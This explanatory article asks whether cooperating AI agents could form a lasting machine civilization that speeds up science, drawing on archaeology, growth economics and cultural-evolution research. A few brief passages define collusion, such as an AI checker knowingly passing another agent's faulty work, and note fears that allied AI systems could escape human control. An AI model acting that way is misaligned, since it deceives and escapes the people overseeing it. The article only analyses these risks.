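# Could cooperating AI systems form a machine civilization that speeds up innovation?

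## What the question means

A machine civilization is a large group of AI systems with specialised roles, rules and inherited knowledge that outlast any one member. Some researchers expect such groups to form as AI systems take on more work, and science and technology to advance much faster once they do. Others doubt that progress would be so fast, think the groups would be dangerous, or doubt that "civilization" is the right word. Writers disputed this last point in 2026 after a group of OpenAI agents organised itself. The subject involves computer science, the economics of research and the archaeology of early cities, which use several of its key words differently.

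### Agents, copies and memory

Most current AI systems are built around a large language model, a program that learned from a large body of text how to produce more text. What it learned is stored in a long list of numbers called the model's weights. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor, without anyone approving each step. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents more briefly as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". In each round of the loop, the model reads its goal and what has happened so far and chooses an action. The surrounding software then carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model reads in the next round.

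An instance is one running copy of a model. Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many instances from the same weights as its computer chips allow. They all start with the same skills, but each processes only its own stream of text, so after an hour of work each instance has information that the others lack.

Everything an agent takes into account at a given step has to fit into its context window, a fixed length of text measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system that cut off any text beyond its 200,000-token window. Longer windows help less than their size suggests. A language model of the usual design relates every token to every other, so n tokens make n² pairs, or 40 billion pairs for 200,000 tokens. Models are also trained on fewer long texts than short ones. Anthropic reports that all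 models recall details less accurately as the window fills, though the decline is gradual and smaller in some models than in others.

Agents therefore need memory outside the context window, and the simplest kind is a file of notes. When Claude played the video game Pokémon, it kept tallies over thousands of steps and maps of the places it had explored. After each reset of its context window, it read the notes and continued playing. If several agents can read and write the same notes, they share a memory, and can still use a finding after the instance that made it has ended.

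The other way around the limit is to spread a task over several windows. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. This can go wrong when the instructions are too brief. Anthropic's engineers saw their orchestrator give three agents little more than the topic, the semiconductor shortage. One agent looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips, while the other two both investigated the supply chains of 2025 and repeated each other's searches. Anthropic now has the orchestrator give each agent an objective, a format for the answer, guidance on tools and sources, and a clear boundary for its task. With such instructions, one agent might research the car-chip shortage, another the supply chains of 2025, and a third the new factories under construction.

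Each of the three could then read tens of thousands of tokens and send back a summary of one or two thousand, and the orchestrator would write its answer from a few pages of summaries instead of everything the agents had read. If an agent leaves a detail out of its summary, the other agents and the orchestrator won't have it unless it is stored in a shared memory. In the 2025 design, the three agents also could not consult one another while they worked, and the orchestrator could not redirect them until they had finished.

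The three agents and their orchestrator are an AI collective, which is a group of agents that exchange information and divide work, whether or not people designed the group.

### Coordination, cooperation, alliance and collusion

The two agents in the semiconductor example failed at coordination, which means fitting actions together when the parties already want the same outcome. Neither gained anything by repeating the other's searches. *Project Sid* (2024), a technical report by the company Altera on simulated societies of AI agents, describes another failure without a conflict of interest. An agent called Bob asks an agent called Abby for a pickaxe. The part of Abby that handles conversation agrees, but the part that chooses actions sends her exploring instead, and Bob tries to mine as if he had the pickaxe.

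Cooperation is harder because it means acting for joint benefit when each party could gain by not doing so. Suppose two rival drug companies each run a research agent. If the agents exchanged lists of failed compounds, both companies would save time, but each would gain more by reading the other's list and withholding its own. Better instructions about who does what would not remove that temptation.

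An alliance is cooperation that the parties expect to continue over many occasions while they keep their separate aims. Whether it holds depends on what each party expects to gain or lose later, so a single successful exchange is weak evidence of an alliance. Collusion is cooperation among AI systems against the wishes of the people responsible for them, for instance when an agent assigned to check another's work passes it knowing that it is faulty. The word has a different meaning in competition law, where two firms that fix prices collude even if their owners approve. Two agents sharing notes could fall under any of these four words, depending on what the agents want and what the people in charge have permitted.

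*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly groups its case studies under miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The distinction matters when interpreting evidence, because many instances of one model working on one task for one company may only need to coordinate, and their success is weak evidence of how agents with different owners would behave. Even instances of the same model can have different aims, because a company can give them opposing instructions.

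### From collective to civilization

Archaeologists have had the most practice at deciding what counts as a civilization, because they have to decide it from ruins. Childe (1950), in *The Urban Revolution*, set out ten criteria that distinguish the earliest cities of Egypt, Mesopotamia, the Indus valley and Central America from any village:

- a larger and denser population;
- full-time specialists who do not produce their own food;
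- a surplus that a god or king collects as tithe or tax;
- monumental public buildings;
- a ruling class free of manual work;
- systems of recording;
- exact sciences such as arithmetic and astronomy;
- sophisticated styles of art;
- regular long-distance trade;
- a state that people belong to by residence and not by kinship.

Much of Childe's list has no counterpart among computer programs, but his reasons for it carry over better. He did not count the flint-workers of Tierra del Fuego as full-time specialists, since they had to spend most of their time hunting. A trade becomes a lasting role only when others supply the food. Writing mattered to him because the officials of a Sumerian temple formed a body that outlived its members, so they needed records that "all their colleagues and successors" could understand. The Inca met much the same need with knotted strings, which suggests that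 durable records are essential and writing is only their most common form.

*Project Sid* defines civilization with machines in mind, as an advanced society with highly developed institutions. The signs of these institutions are specialised roles, organised governance and advances in areas such as science, art and commerce. This definition overlaps heavily with Childe's but differs in two important ways. Altera wants agents that can live and progress within human civilization, so its definition does not require a separate society of machines. The definition also includes scientific advance. If a group must advance science to count as a civilization, the definition already partly answers whether machine civilizations advance science. It seems better to leave the advances out of the definition and look for them afterwards.

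With that removed, four tests remain for an AI collective:

1. Its specialised roles last, so that when one instance stops, another takes over the same job.
2. It has rules that members generally follow, and some way of dealing with those who do not.
3. Later members inherit what earlier ones learned and start from there.
4. It survives the loss of any single member, including the orchestrator.

The semiconductor team fails nearly all of these tests. It has roles, but they end when the answer goes out. Nothing it learned passes to the next team, and if the orchestrator stops, so does everything else. In a Bronze Age city, a full-time metalworker was evidence of a surplus and of institutions to protect him, but an engineer can turn an agent into a "metalworker" with one line of instructions. Only persistence distinguishes the two cases, so the test for roles needs a strict reading. A collective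 could still depend on people and pass all four tests. It might rely on a company for electricity and chips, much as Childe's craftsmen relied on grain that peasants grew.

Inheritance also comes in degrees. Cumulative culture is knowledge that grows because each generation improves on what it inherits. Childe points out that modern Europeans still use the Sumerians' divisions of the day and the hour, with only very slight improvements. A population of agents that copied its archive faithfully but never improved it would pass the third test and still have no cumulative culture.

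### What counts as innovation

Innovation is new and useful knowledge or technique. This excludes a proof that somebody already published decades ago and a new chemical that has no use. Novelty and usefulness are not easy to observe, so people count papers, patents or lines of code instead.

Such counts are poor measures even for human research. A scientist can publish one finding as five papers, and a program can grow by thousands of lines without doing anything new. AI agents make the problem worse because they produce text so easily. The two agents that repeated each other's searches would have produced two reports on the supply chains of 2025, and counting them would double the measured output without any added knowledge.

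Lists of important discoveries avoid some of this but introduce a different distortion. One reader in the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, claimed to have compared four such lists. On his count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of journals rose by about the same factor. If he is right, the total number of recognised advances hardly changed. But he did not publish the data in the discussion, and other readers objected that the same pattern would appear if earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries, or if a research community can recognise only so many results at a time. At best, his figures are a reason not to measure progress by the number of journals, but they cannot settle how productive science is.

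A result is more informative evidence if someone outside the group has checked it and then used it. The best evidence would be how long the same result would have taken without the group, but researchers can usually only estimate this.

### Three claims in one question

The question combines three claims, any of which can be true without the others: that AI systems cooperate over long periods, that they accumulate knowledge as a group, and that this makes innovation faster than it would otherwise be.

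Agents could cooperate for years to run a warehouse without passing on anything they learn. Knowledge could accumulate among agents that never cooperate in the strict sense. Instances of one model with a single aim need only coordinate, and rivals can build on each other's published work without any agreement. One very fast agent working alone could speed up discovery.

A collective that accumulates knowledge may still fail to speed up discovery. Economists and AI researchers often measure research effort, the amount of thinking devoted to discovery, in human-equivalent researchers. A million AI instances might add a great deal of research effort, but many projects contain a bottleneck, a step that extra agents cannot speed up and that limits the speed of the whole project. If a laboratory spends half its time thinking and half waiting for cells to grow, even instantaneous thinking would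 only double its pace.

The third claim also does not state what the comparison is. Almost any useful AI system speeds up discovery compared with a world without AI. That comparison would show that additional research effort helps, which few people dispute, but not whether roles, rules and inherited knowledge contributed anything. The fairer comparison is with agents that have the same models and computing power but work separately. Much of the evidence that enthusiasts cite concerns the comparison with no AI.

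### Where the idea came from

The idea that machines might do science as a community predates the language models that now make it look practical. In *The Scientific Community Metaphor*, Kornfeld and Hewitt (1981) argued that scientific research succeeds because many people work at once (concurrency) and hold different views (pluralism). They applied this to software design and developed a version of the programming language Ether in which many processes could work on a problem in parallel, as scientists do. They were interested in how a community solves problems and did not forecast a society of machines.

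Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) compares a single mind to a society, explaining its intelligence as the product of many simple parts that have no minds of their own. Minsky called these parts agents, which causes some confusion today because a single AI agent can already plan, write and use tools by itself. His suggestion that a group can have abilities that none of its members has is still relevant.

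In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of the chapter, says that adding intellects or organising them better would improve such a system, and that it does best on tasks that split into parallel parts. Digital minds would have some advantages over human members, since a company could copy them at will, copies would tend to share goals, and some kinds could share memories. The summary adds its own doubt that ten times as many people looking for one fact on the internet would find it much sooner, whereas one person thinking ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time.

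There are four main views on this question. The first is that a huge and very fast AI workforce would compress decades of discovery into a few years. The second is that discovery has always come more from societies and their institutions than from single minds, so progress would depend on what kind of society AI systems join or build. Sceptics of both views argue that more agents would not amount to a civilization and would not speed up discovery much, because other things limit it. Finally, some researchers fear the cooperation itself, because AI systems that ally with one another could escape human control.

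## The view that a huge, fast AI workforce would compress decades of discovery

Good scientists are rare, take decades to train and can work on only a few problems in a lifetime. If AI systems could do the thinking in research as well as good scientists, a company could run as many AI scientists as its chips allowed. People who hold this view mostly make claims about what would follow once AI systems match human researchers, and they are much less sure when that will happen.

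### What digital workers could do that people cannot

This view depends most on the fact that AI systems can be copied. Training a human researcher takes years, and much of what an experienced researcher knows is hard to teach. An AI system's code and memory are files. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, points out that a copy therefore has the original's experience as well as its talent. If an agent had spent a month learning the quirks of one laboratory's measurements, the laboratory could start fifty copies the next morning, each with that month's experience, and stop them when the work ran out. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, adds that a company could copy a whole team that works well together and put it on a thousand projects. Since all the copies would share the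 cost of training, it would also be worth training the original far more deeply than any person, with the equivalent of a doctorate in every relevant field.

Speed helps with work that cannot be split up, such as a long proof in which every step depends on the one before. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that he expects powerful AI to take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At that rate, a year of uninterrupted thinking would take between four days and five weeks. Operators could also use the same chips to run more copies or to let fewer copies think for longer.

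AI instances can pass on what they learn through a shared file of notes, as agents already do. A more ambitious method is to update the weights that many instances run from. An operator can use each instance's experience to calculate small changes to the weights, average them and apply the result to all. Patel compares this to Tesla's driving software, which can learn from the records of millions of drivers. In research, if one instance hit a dead end, every instance could be trained on that finding by the next day.

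This is much less available today than copying. Companies generally freeze a model's weights before they release it, and Genewein and colleagues list learning on the job among the abilities current systems still need. They also caution that a record of someone else's actions can lack the causal information a learner needs to make good decisions.

Instances could also communicate with each other much faster than people can. A language model can already read several books in seconds. Patel expects future models to exchange their internal numerical representations without turning them into words, so that there would be "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". This is a guess about technology that does not yet exist in the form he describes, and he himself notes that having to put a thought into a few words forces the speaker to compress it into something useful. Genewein and colleagues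 report a related argument by N. Lawrence, who thinks that people form deep models of the world partly because they can communicate so little at a time. If that is right, very fast channels could hinder scientific work, a large part of which is compressing many observations into a short theory.

The last advantage is a leader who can talk to everyone. The head of a big company learns about most of it from filtered reports. Patel's example is Sundar Pichai, who cannot personally oversee Google's 200,000 employees. In an automated Google, copies of an AI chief executive would replace the 30,000 middle managers, and a central "mega-Sundar" would send out specialised copies and absorb what they learned. In a research organisation, such a leader might notice that two distant teams are stuck on the same problem, or move a thousand workers off a failing project in an afternoon. Genewein and colleagues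 also expect less need for deep hierarchies.

However, a leader with a single context window would have to rely on summaries, like the orchestrator in the semiconductor example. It could consider everything its workers know only if their knowledge could be merged, and merging is one of the least developed of these abilities.

### The scenarios and their figures

Amodei calls his version a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It consists of millions of instances of one model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Each instance can work alone for days or weeks and can operate laboratory equipment through a computer. He expects biology and medicine to progress as much in the five to ten years after such a system exists as they would have in 50 to 100 years with human scientists.

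That is roughly a tenfold acceleration, which may seem modest for millions of workers who think up to a hundred times as fast as people. Amodei deliberately makes a large allowance for delays that faster thinking cannot shorten. Cells grow at their own pace, trials on people take years, and some data do not exist yet. He is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one.

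Amodei argues that a larger number of talented researchers could raise the rate of major discoveries in biology tenfold or more. He estimates that about one such discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many researchers could pursue them at once.

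The argument is plausible, but it benefits from hindsight. A neglected clue is easy to identify once somebody has shown its use, but the equally promising clues that led nowhere are much harder to count. Repeated success by the same people could also partly reflect better laboratories and easier access to money, although Amodei notes that many of the successful projects were poorly funded.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei described a larger country. He asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He offered the number as an illustration and used the scenario to warn of danger. Fortune (2026) reported him as saying that such a country might be the most serious national security threat in a century.

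Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give the most detailed calculation in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They estimate that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these would let the AI population grow about 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. If AI systems began with the research effort of 100,000 experts, they would match the world's roughly ten million human researchers in about 17 months.

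However, more researchers do not produce proportionally more progress, because each advance tends to make the next one harder and people who work in parallel get in one another's way. Using an equation from growth economics that includes both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years, or nearly double every year, to deliver a century of progress in that decade. In their conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year after AI systems match people. After a decade, it would be about ten million times as large, enough for more than 300 years of progress if thinking were all that research needed. In their aggressive scenario, effort keeps growing 25-fold a year for the whole decade.

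Since research also needs experiments and equipment, they round the requirement up to 1,000-fold and then multiply it by ten, to 10,000-fold. The conservative scenario still clears it easily. They give several reasons for thinking that physical limits would not be decisive:

- Progress is an average over all fields, so mathematics and computer science could race ahead while drug trials stayed slow.
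- AI researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years of thought on choosing the most informative experiments, and could get more out of old data.
- Simulations could replace some of the physical work.

They conclude that a century in a decade is more likely than not.

The extra factor of ten is an assumption, and much depends on it. A field with a bottleneck might not achieve the projected progress with any amount of research effort. If the "century of progress" is an average across fields, it could also arrive while medicine barely advanced, even though Amodei expects some of the greatest benefits in medicine.

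Patel focuses on how automated companies would be organised and gives no overall rate of progress. He expects them to learn and improve much faster than human companies because they could copy whatever worked, including a successful department or an entire company with its culture and expertise intact. Human companies do this badly. He thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for its AI chief executive alone. He sees only a 25% chance that such firms will work roughly as he describes.

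The economist Robin Hanson described a similar workforce in *The Age of Em* (2016). His workers are emulations, software copies of particular human brains, which employers could duplicate and run faster than the originals. Patel instead assumes the workers would be descendants of today's language models, which would not have to resemble any particular person.

### When the workforce builds its own successors

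These scenarios become more extreme if AI systems also do AI research. AI systems would then design better ones, a process called recursive self-improvement, and the AI workforce would grow and improve faster. In 2024, Amodei thought this would probably happen but would matter less than many people imagined, because additional intelligence brings diminishing returns.

By September 2026 Amodei was more worried. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, he describes recursive self-improvement as "starting to happen" across the industry, though not yet fully autonomously. He is describing people and AI systems building AI together, which is some way from an AI workforce that improves itself unaided.

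It is unclear how far the process would go. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that AI research on software alone would produce accelerating progress. Genewein and colleagues think improvement could grow explosively or fizzle out quickly, and note that even purely digital researchers have to wait for their experiments to finish. Amodei's account also deserves some caution, because he runs a company that sells these systems and, Outlook India reports, has taken a first formal step towards a stock market listing. He does propose giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, which would make claims like his easier to check.

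Amodei still expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he now wants companies to improve their models more slowly. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

A natural objection is that each advance makes the next one harder. Genewein and colleagues answer it with a short calculation based on Moore's law, the long-running trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping the trend going took about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. The chip industry needed decades to find and train them. How long would it take to increase the number of AI researchers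 18-fold?

The answer depends on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in software. If a new algorithm does the same work with a third of the computation, effective compute triples on the same chips. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends: 1.5-fold for computing power per dollar, 2.5-fold for spending on hardware and threefold for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. At tenfold a year, 18-fold growth takes log₁₀ 18 ≈ 1.26 years, or about 15 months. They say 18 times as many artificial researchers could then run at the same cost.

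"At the same cost" is not quite right, because one of the three trends is a rise in spending. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that they should discount it, and suggest that the numbers may then be a bit lower. Without the 2.5-fold rise in spending, growth is 1.5 × 3 = 4.5-fold a year, and reaching 18-fold takes about 23 months. The extra eight months matter, but they hardly change the argument, because two years is still very short compared with the decades that the human workforce needed. A company willing to pay more could avoid the two-year wait by taking chips from other work within hours or installing new ones within weeks.

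The calculation also makes larger assumptions. It starts from an artificial researcher that is already as capable as a human one, and assumes that the three trends continue after that point and that the gains go into running more copies. Fewer copies will run if researchers of that quality need much larger models, or if companies use the new computing power for training. The calculation also assumes that each copy adds as much as an additional human researcher would, and it covers only the thinking. If 18 times as many chip designers share one fabrication plant, they may spend most of their time waiting for it.

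In the history of Moore's law, an 18-fold increase in researchers only kept progress at the same pace. The calculation therefore shows that AI could quickly supply the extra labour that harder research demands. Any acceleration would have to come later, if the workforce kept growing severalfold every year while research became harder at roughly its historical rate.

### Whether a million copies are a million researchers

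All of these figures count each running copy as a researcher. Yet copies of one model start with the same knowledge and habits of thought. Given the same problem, they may propose the same hypothesis and overlook the same mistake, in which case a million copies would achieve only what one could with much more time. Genewein and colleagues attribute the intelligence of human organisations mainly to parallel work and to the diversity that comes with specialisation. Copies can clearly work in parallel, but Genewein and colleagues consider it an open research question whether a group of identical models with different instructions can also gain from diversity. They add that specialisation in today's AI collectives is often superficial.

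Amodei replies that the copies need not stay identical. They could work independently on unrelated tasks, or companies could give groups of them extra training so that each group is especially good at one kind of work. Patel also expects specialised copies, but he regards a single mind as an advantage too. Human employees often have different goals from their company's, or lack the judgement to see what matters. He argues that copies of one chief executive would have neither problem, so the whole firm could follow one coherent plan.

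The first reply works well for dividing labour. A copy trained on protein chemistry and another trained on statistics can do different jobs, and a million copies working on a million unrelated problems do not need to disagree. But specialists descended from one model could still share faults that their extra training never touched. Patel's two hopes also conflict, because the copies become more alike as a central mind absorbs and redistributes more of what they learn. He accepts that a very large firm's plans could stop matching reality and relies on market profits and losses to correct them, but basic research often has no such signal for years.

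Amodei's own examples show why this could matter. He says the scientific community failed for years to support promising work, including the research behind mRNA vaccines. That research continued because one of its inventors disagreed with most of her colleagues about its prospects. In a workforce descended from a single model, the applicant and all the reviewers might share the same doubts. A leader could order some copies to pursue ideas the others consider hopeless, but it would choose those ideas with the same judgement that had rejected them.

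## The view that discovery comes from societies and institutions, not single minds

If every AI scientist descends from one model, adding more will not remove the faults they share. Some researchers conclude more broadly that discovery has always depended at least as much on how people were organised as on how clever any of them were, and they expect the same of AI systems. On this view, a million agents might achieve a great deal or very little, depending on how well they divide work, disagree and remember.

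### Earlier leaps in intelligence

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that the popular picture of a single machine mind improving itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong. In their account, each earlier leap in intelligence created a larger social unit that could do what its members could not. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the social group. Language let knowledge build up over generations, so nobody had to rediscover all of it. Writing, law and bureaucracy coordinated people over longer periods than any of them could plan for. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding their role in the whole economy.

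Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. An agent with a hard problem could coordinate copies of itself, and a copy that got stuck could start a group of its own. They therefore want engineers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves.

The history supports a weaker claim than theirs. Organisation clearly adds a lot to capable individuals, but the history does not show that it can replace capability. They say earlier leaps were not upgrades to individual brains, but the primate research they cite, by the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, links larger groups to a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain. Social life and better brains probably drove each other. Writing and law are stronger examples for their view, because human brains have changed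 little since the first scribes.

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) suggests that a society keeps producing new ideas because its members set each other new problems. Its first example is the board game Go. Someone who plays alone and wants to surround as much territory as possible only has to put stones along the edge of the board, and then has nothing left to learn. Playing against opponents has occupied people for millennia, because each player's improvement gives the other a new problem to solve. The paper calls such a self-generated series of challenges an autocurriculum.

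Competition can also lead competitors to repeat old strategies instead of finding new ones. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, players who adapt to each other keep relearning the same three moves. Leibo and colleagues suggest that humans escaped such cycles through an exceptionally long cultural memory, which lets new ideas build on old ones.

Go also provides some evidence that machines can contribute to that process. Professional players' decisions hardly improved from 1950 to 2016, then improved suddenly after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues report in *Machine Culture* that players not only copied the program but also developed moves unlike its play or earlier human play. However, the researchers who measured the improvement used a similar program to judge the moves, so the result may partly reflect players choosing moves closer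 to those such programs would choose.

Eric Drexler (2019) proposed a different alternative to the single mind in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each with a limited task such as translating a text, designing a circuit or developing new services. Together they could do whatever a general AI system could do, and improve their own technology, without any one system pursuing an overall goal. Drexler's services could be much less like a society than the agents Evans and colleagues imagine, because a service can finish its task and stop, with no lasting role or stake in what happens next.

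### Arguments inside a single model

Evans and colleagues also rely on an experiment with reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote, compared two of these, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with related models without reasoning training. The researchers collected the models' working on 8,262 problems and had another language model count signs of conversation, such as a question followed by an answer or one line of thought contradicting another.

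DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning was about 34 percentage points more likely than its counterpart's to contain questions and answers, even after adjusting for length. On one chemistry problem, R1's reasoning broke off with an objection that it was considering the wrong compound, while its counterpart's continued straight to a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues call this kind of internal argument a "society of thought".

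These counts show only that conversation and good reasoning occur together. To test whether the conversation improves the reasoning, Kim and colleagues experimented on a smaller model, with 8 billion weights, that DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They used a tool that breaks the model's internal activity down into 32,768 patterns, or features. One feature is active on words such as "Oh!" that express surprise in a conversation. The researchers added this feature to the model's activity at every step while it worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. In each puzzle, the model had to reach a target using a few given numbers. To make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, it could calculate (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

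Adding the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while subtracting it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. With the feature added, the model's reasoning contained more self-questioning, changes of approach and checks of its results.

It is less clear that conversation itself caused the improvement. When Kim and colleagues tried randomly chosen conversational features, accuracy rose only about four points more than with random features unrelated to conversation. Much of the 28-point gain may therefore come from surprise in particular, which could prompt the model to check its work.

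They also trained a model with 3 billion weights on the same kind of puzzle, rewarding it only for correct answers in the right format. During training, its output came to include more self-questioning and more conflict between approaches, although neither was rewarded. Models first trained on solutions written as dialogues improved faster than models first trained on monologues about the same problems. After 40 steps, accuracy was about 38% with dialogues and 28% with monologues. For a second small model, Llama-3.2-3B, it was 40% with dialogues and 18% with monologues after 150 steps. In the first case, a model without either kind of preparation eventually caught up, so the dialogues mainly shortened training.

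Evans and colleagues write that this conversational structure "causally accounts for" the reasoning models' advantage on hard tasks. That claim is too strong for evidence from an intervention on one small model and one kind of puzzle. Kim and colleagues are more careful, acknowledging that their training experiments used small models and simple tasks.

The result is also awkward for a theory about societies, because a single model produced all the voices. If a model can argue productively with itself, it has less need of other models. The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) explain in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* why it might still need them. An internal argument can catch an arithmetic mistake, but if the model's training data left out some chemical interaction, the critics it simulates will generally lack that information too.

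### The collective brain

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich modelled the effect of a group's size on its knowledge in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). He wanted to explain why the people of Tasmania seemed to have lost skills, such as making bone tools and warm clothing, after rising seas cut them off from Australia. He and others later used the term "collective brain" for the general idea that what a population can invent and remember depends on how many minds it connects.

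In the model, N learners all try to copy the most skilled member of their group. Most of them do worse than the expert, but a few do better through luck or a good idea. The average skill in the group changes each generation by

−α + β(ε + ln N)

Here α is how far the most common result falls short of the expert, β is how much the results vary, ε is a constant of about 0.577, and ln N is the natural logarithm of the number of learners. The most skilled of N people is, on average, β ln N above the group's mean. Learners who copy that person end up, on average, α − βε below that person's level. If β ln N is larger than α − βε, the next generation is more skilled than the last.

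With α = 7 and β = 1, the two cancel when ln N = 6.423, or about 616 learners. A larger group keeps improving, while a smaller one gradually loses the skill, although it could keep a simpler skill with a lower α.

The formula contains the logarithm of N, so additional learners bring diminishing returns. With the same α and β, average skill grows by about 2.8 units a generation among 10,000 learners and by about 7.4 among a million, which is less than three times as fast with a hundred times as many learners.

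Software would also change the other terms. If an agent can copy a skill exactly, α is zero and even a tiny group can preserve it. But exact copies do not vary, so β is also zero and the skill never improves. To improve it, AI instances would have to try different things and recognise which worked best. Researchers have begun to test how AI agents share knowledge, but most of the evidence for Henrich's theory comes from people.

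Some of the evidence for this view comes from the Pacific. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared the fishing and foraging tools of ten island societies. Larger societies generally had more kinds of tools, and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71.

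Krist Vaesen and colleagues rejected the theory in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They argued that Henrich's model unrealistically assumes people learn from the best expert in the population, when people in small societies often learn from their parents. They also found the evidence inconsistent, since several studies of hunter-gatherers had found no link between population size and the number or complexity of tools.

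Henrich and colleagues replied the same year that models with other kinds of learning give the same broad result. They added that the theory concerns the number of people who exchange knowledge. The population of one tribe is a poor measure of that number if its members trade with and marry people from neighbouring tribes.

The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test against the past because archaeologists can rarely tell how many people learned from one another. The theory is best supported as an explanation of how isolation can destroy difficult skills, and is much weaker at predicting how fast a large population will invent things.

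More contact can even slow a group's progress. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016), Maxime Derex and Boyd had groups of people improve a product in a computer game. In some groups, everyone could learn from everyone else. In others of the same size, members were in contact with only part of the group at a time. The fully connected players soon copied whoever was ahead and stopped exploring other paths. Only the partly connected groups found the most complex solutions, which combined discoveries from different paths.

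The game was designed to reward such combinations, so it cannot show how often real research works this way. Its results still count against Patel's plan for a central mind that absorbs what every copy learns and passes it on. A firm organized this way might do better if it kept some teams ignorant of each other's progress for a while.

Singer and Garzino Demo give a medical example. For decades, doctors argued over whether stomach acid or bacteria caused peptic ulcers. An influential mid-twentieth-century study seemed to rule out bacteria, and research on a bacterial cause nearly stopped. A few dissenters continued, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published the evidence that led to the bacterial explanation. Many neglected hypotheses deserve their neglect, though, and a community that protects dissenters has to support work on those too.

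### Whether diversity beats ability

Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004) made a bolder claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their computer model, problem solvers look for the highest number on a ring of 2,000 random numbers. Each solver has three fixed step lengths, such as 2, 5 and 11. It checks the numbers that many places ahead, moves if it finds a higher one, and stops when none of the three is higher. In a team, the next solver continues from where the last one stopped.

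Ten solvers picked at random beat the ten best individual solvers by about two points on a 100-point scale. The best solvers tended to have similar step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved that a team of randomly chosen solvers will almost certainly beat a team of the best individuals if the teams are large enough and come from a vast pool. The theorem assumes that no solver always finds the best answer and that for every worse answer, at least one solver can improve on it.

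In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the assumptions nearly guarantee the conclusion. A large enough random team always succeeds because, for each sticking point, it will include someone who can get past it. In a vast pool, the best individuals are effectively copies of one solver, which by assumption sometimes fails. Thompson also argued that the random team's success in the computer model came from randomness, not diversity.

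Singer defended the original interpretation in 2019, but that same year he, Patrick Grim and other colleagues showed that the result depends on the kind of problem. On a ring of random numbers, knowing one number doesn't help predict the next, so nobody can learn where to look. When they made neighbouring numbers more alike, teams of the best performers could beat diverse ones. Most scientific fields have patterns that an expert can learn, so the theorem gives little reason to expect diverse teams to generally beat expert ones.

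Thompson's objection applies differently to AI, though. A team of identical experts is an unrealistic rival for a human team, but a company gets one when it runs many instances of its best model. For diversity to be an advantage, those instances would still have to do worse than a mixed team on the problem at hand, and a much better model might outperform a varied group of weaker ones.

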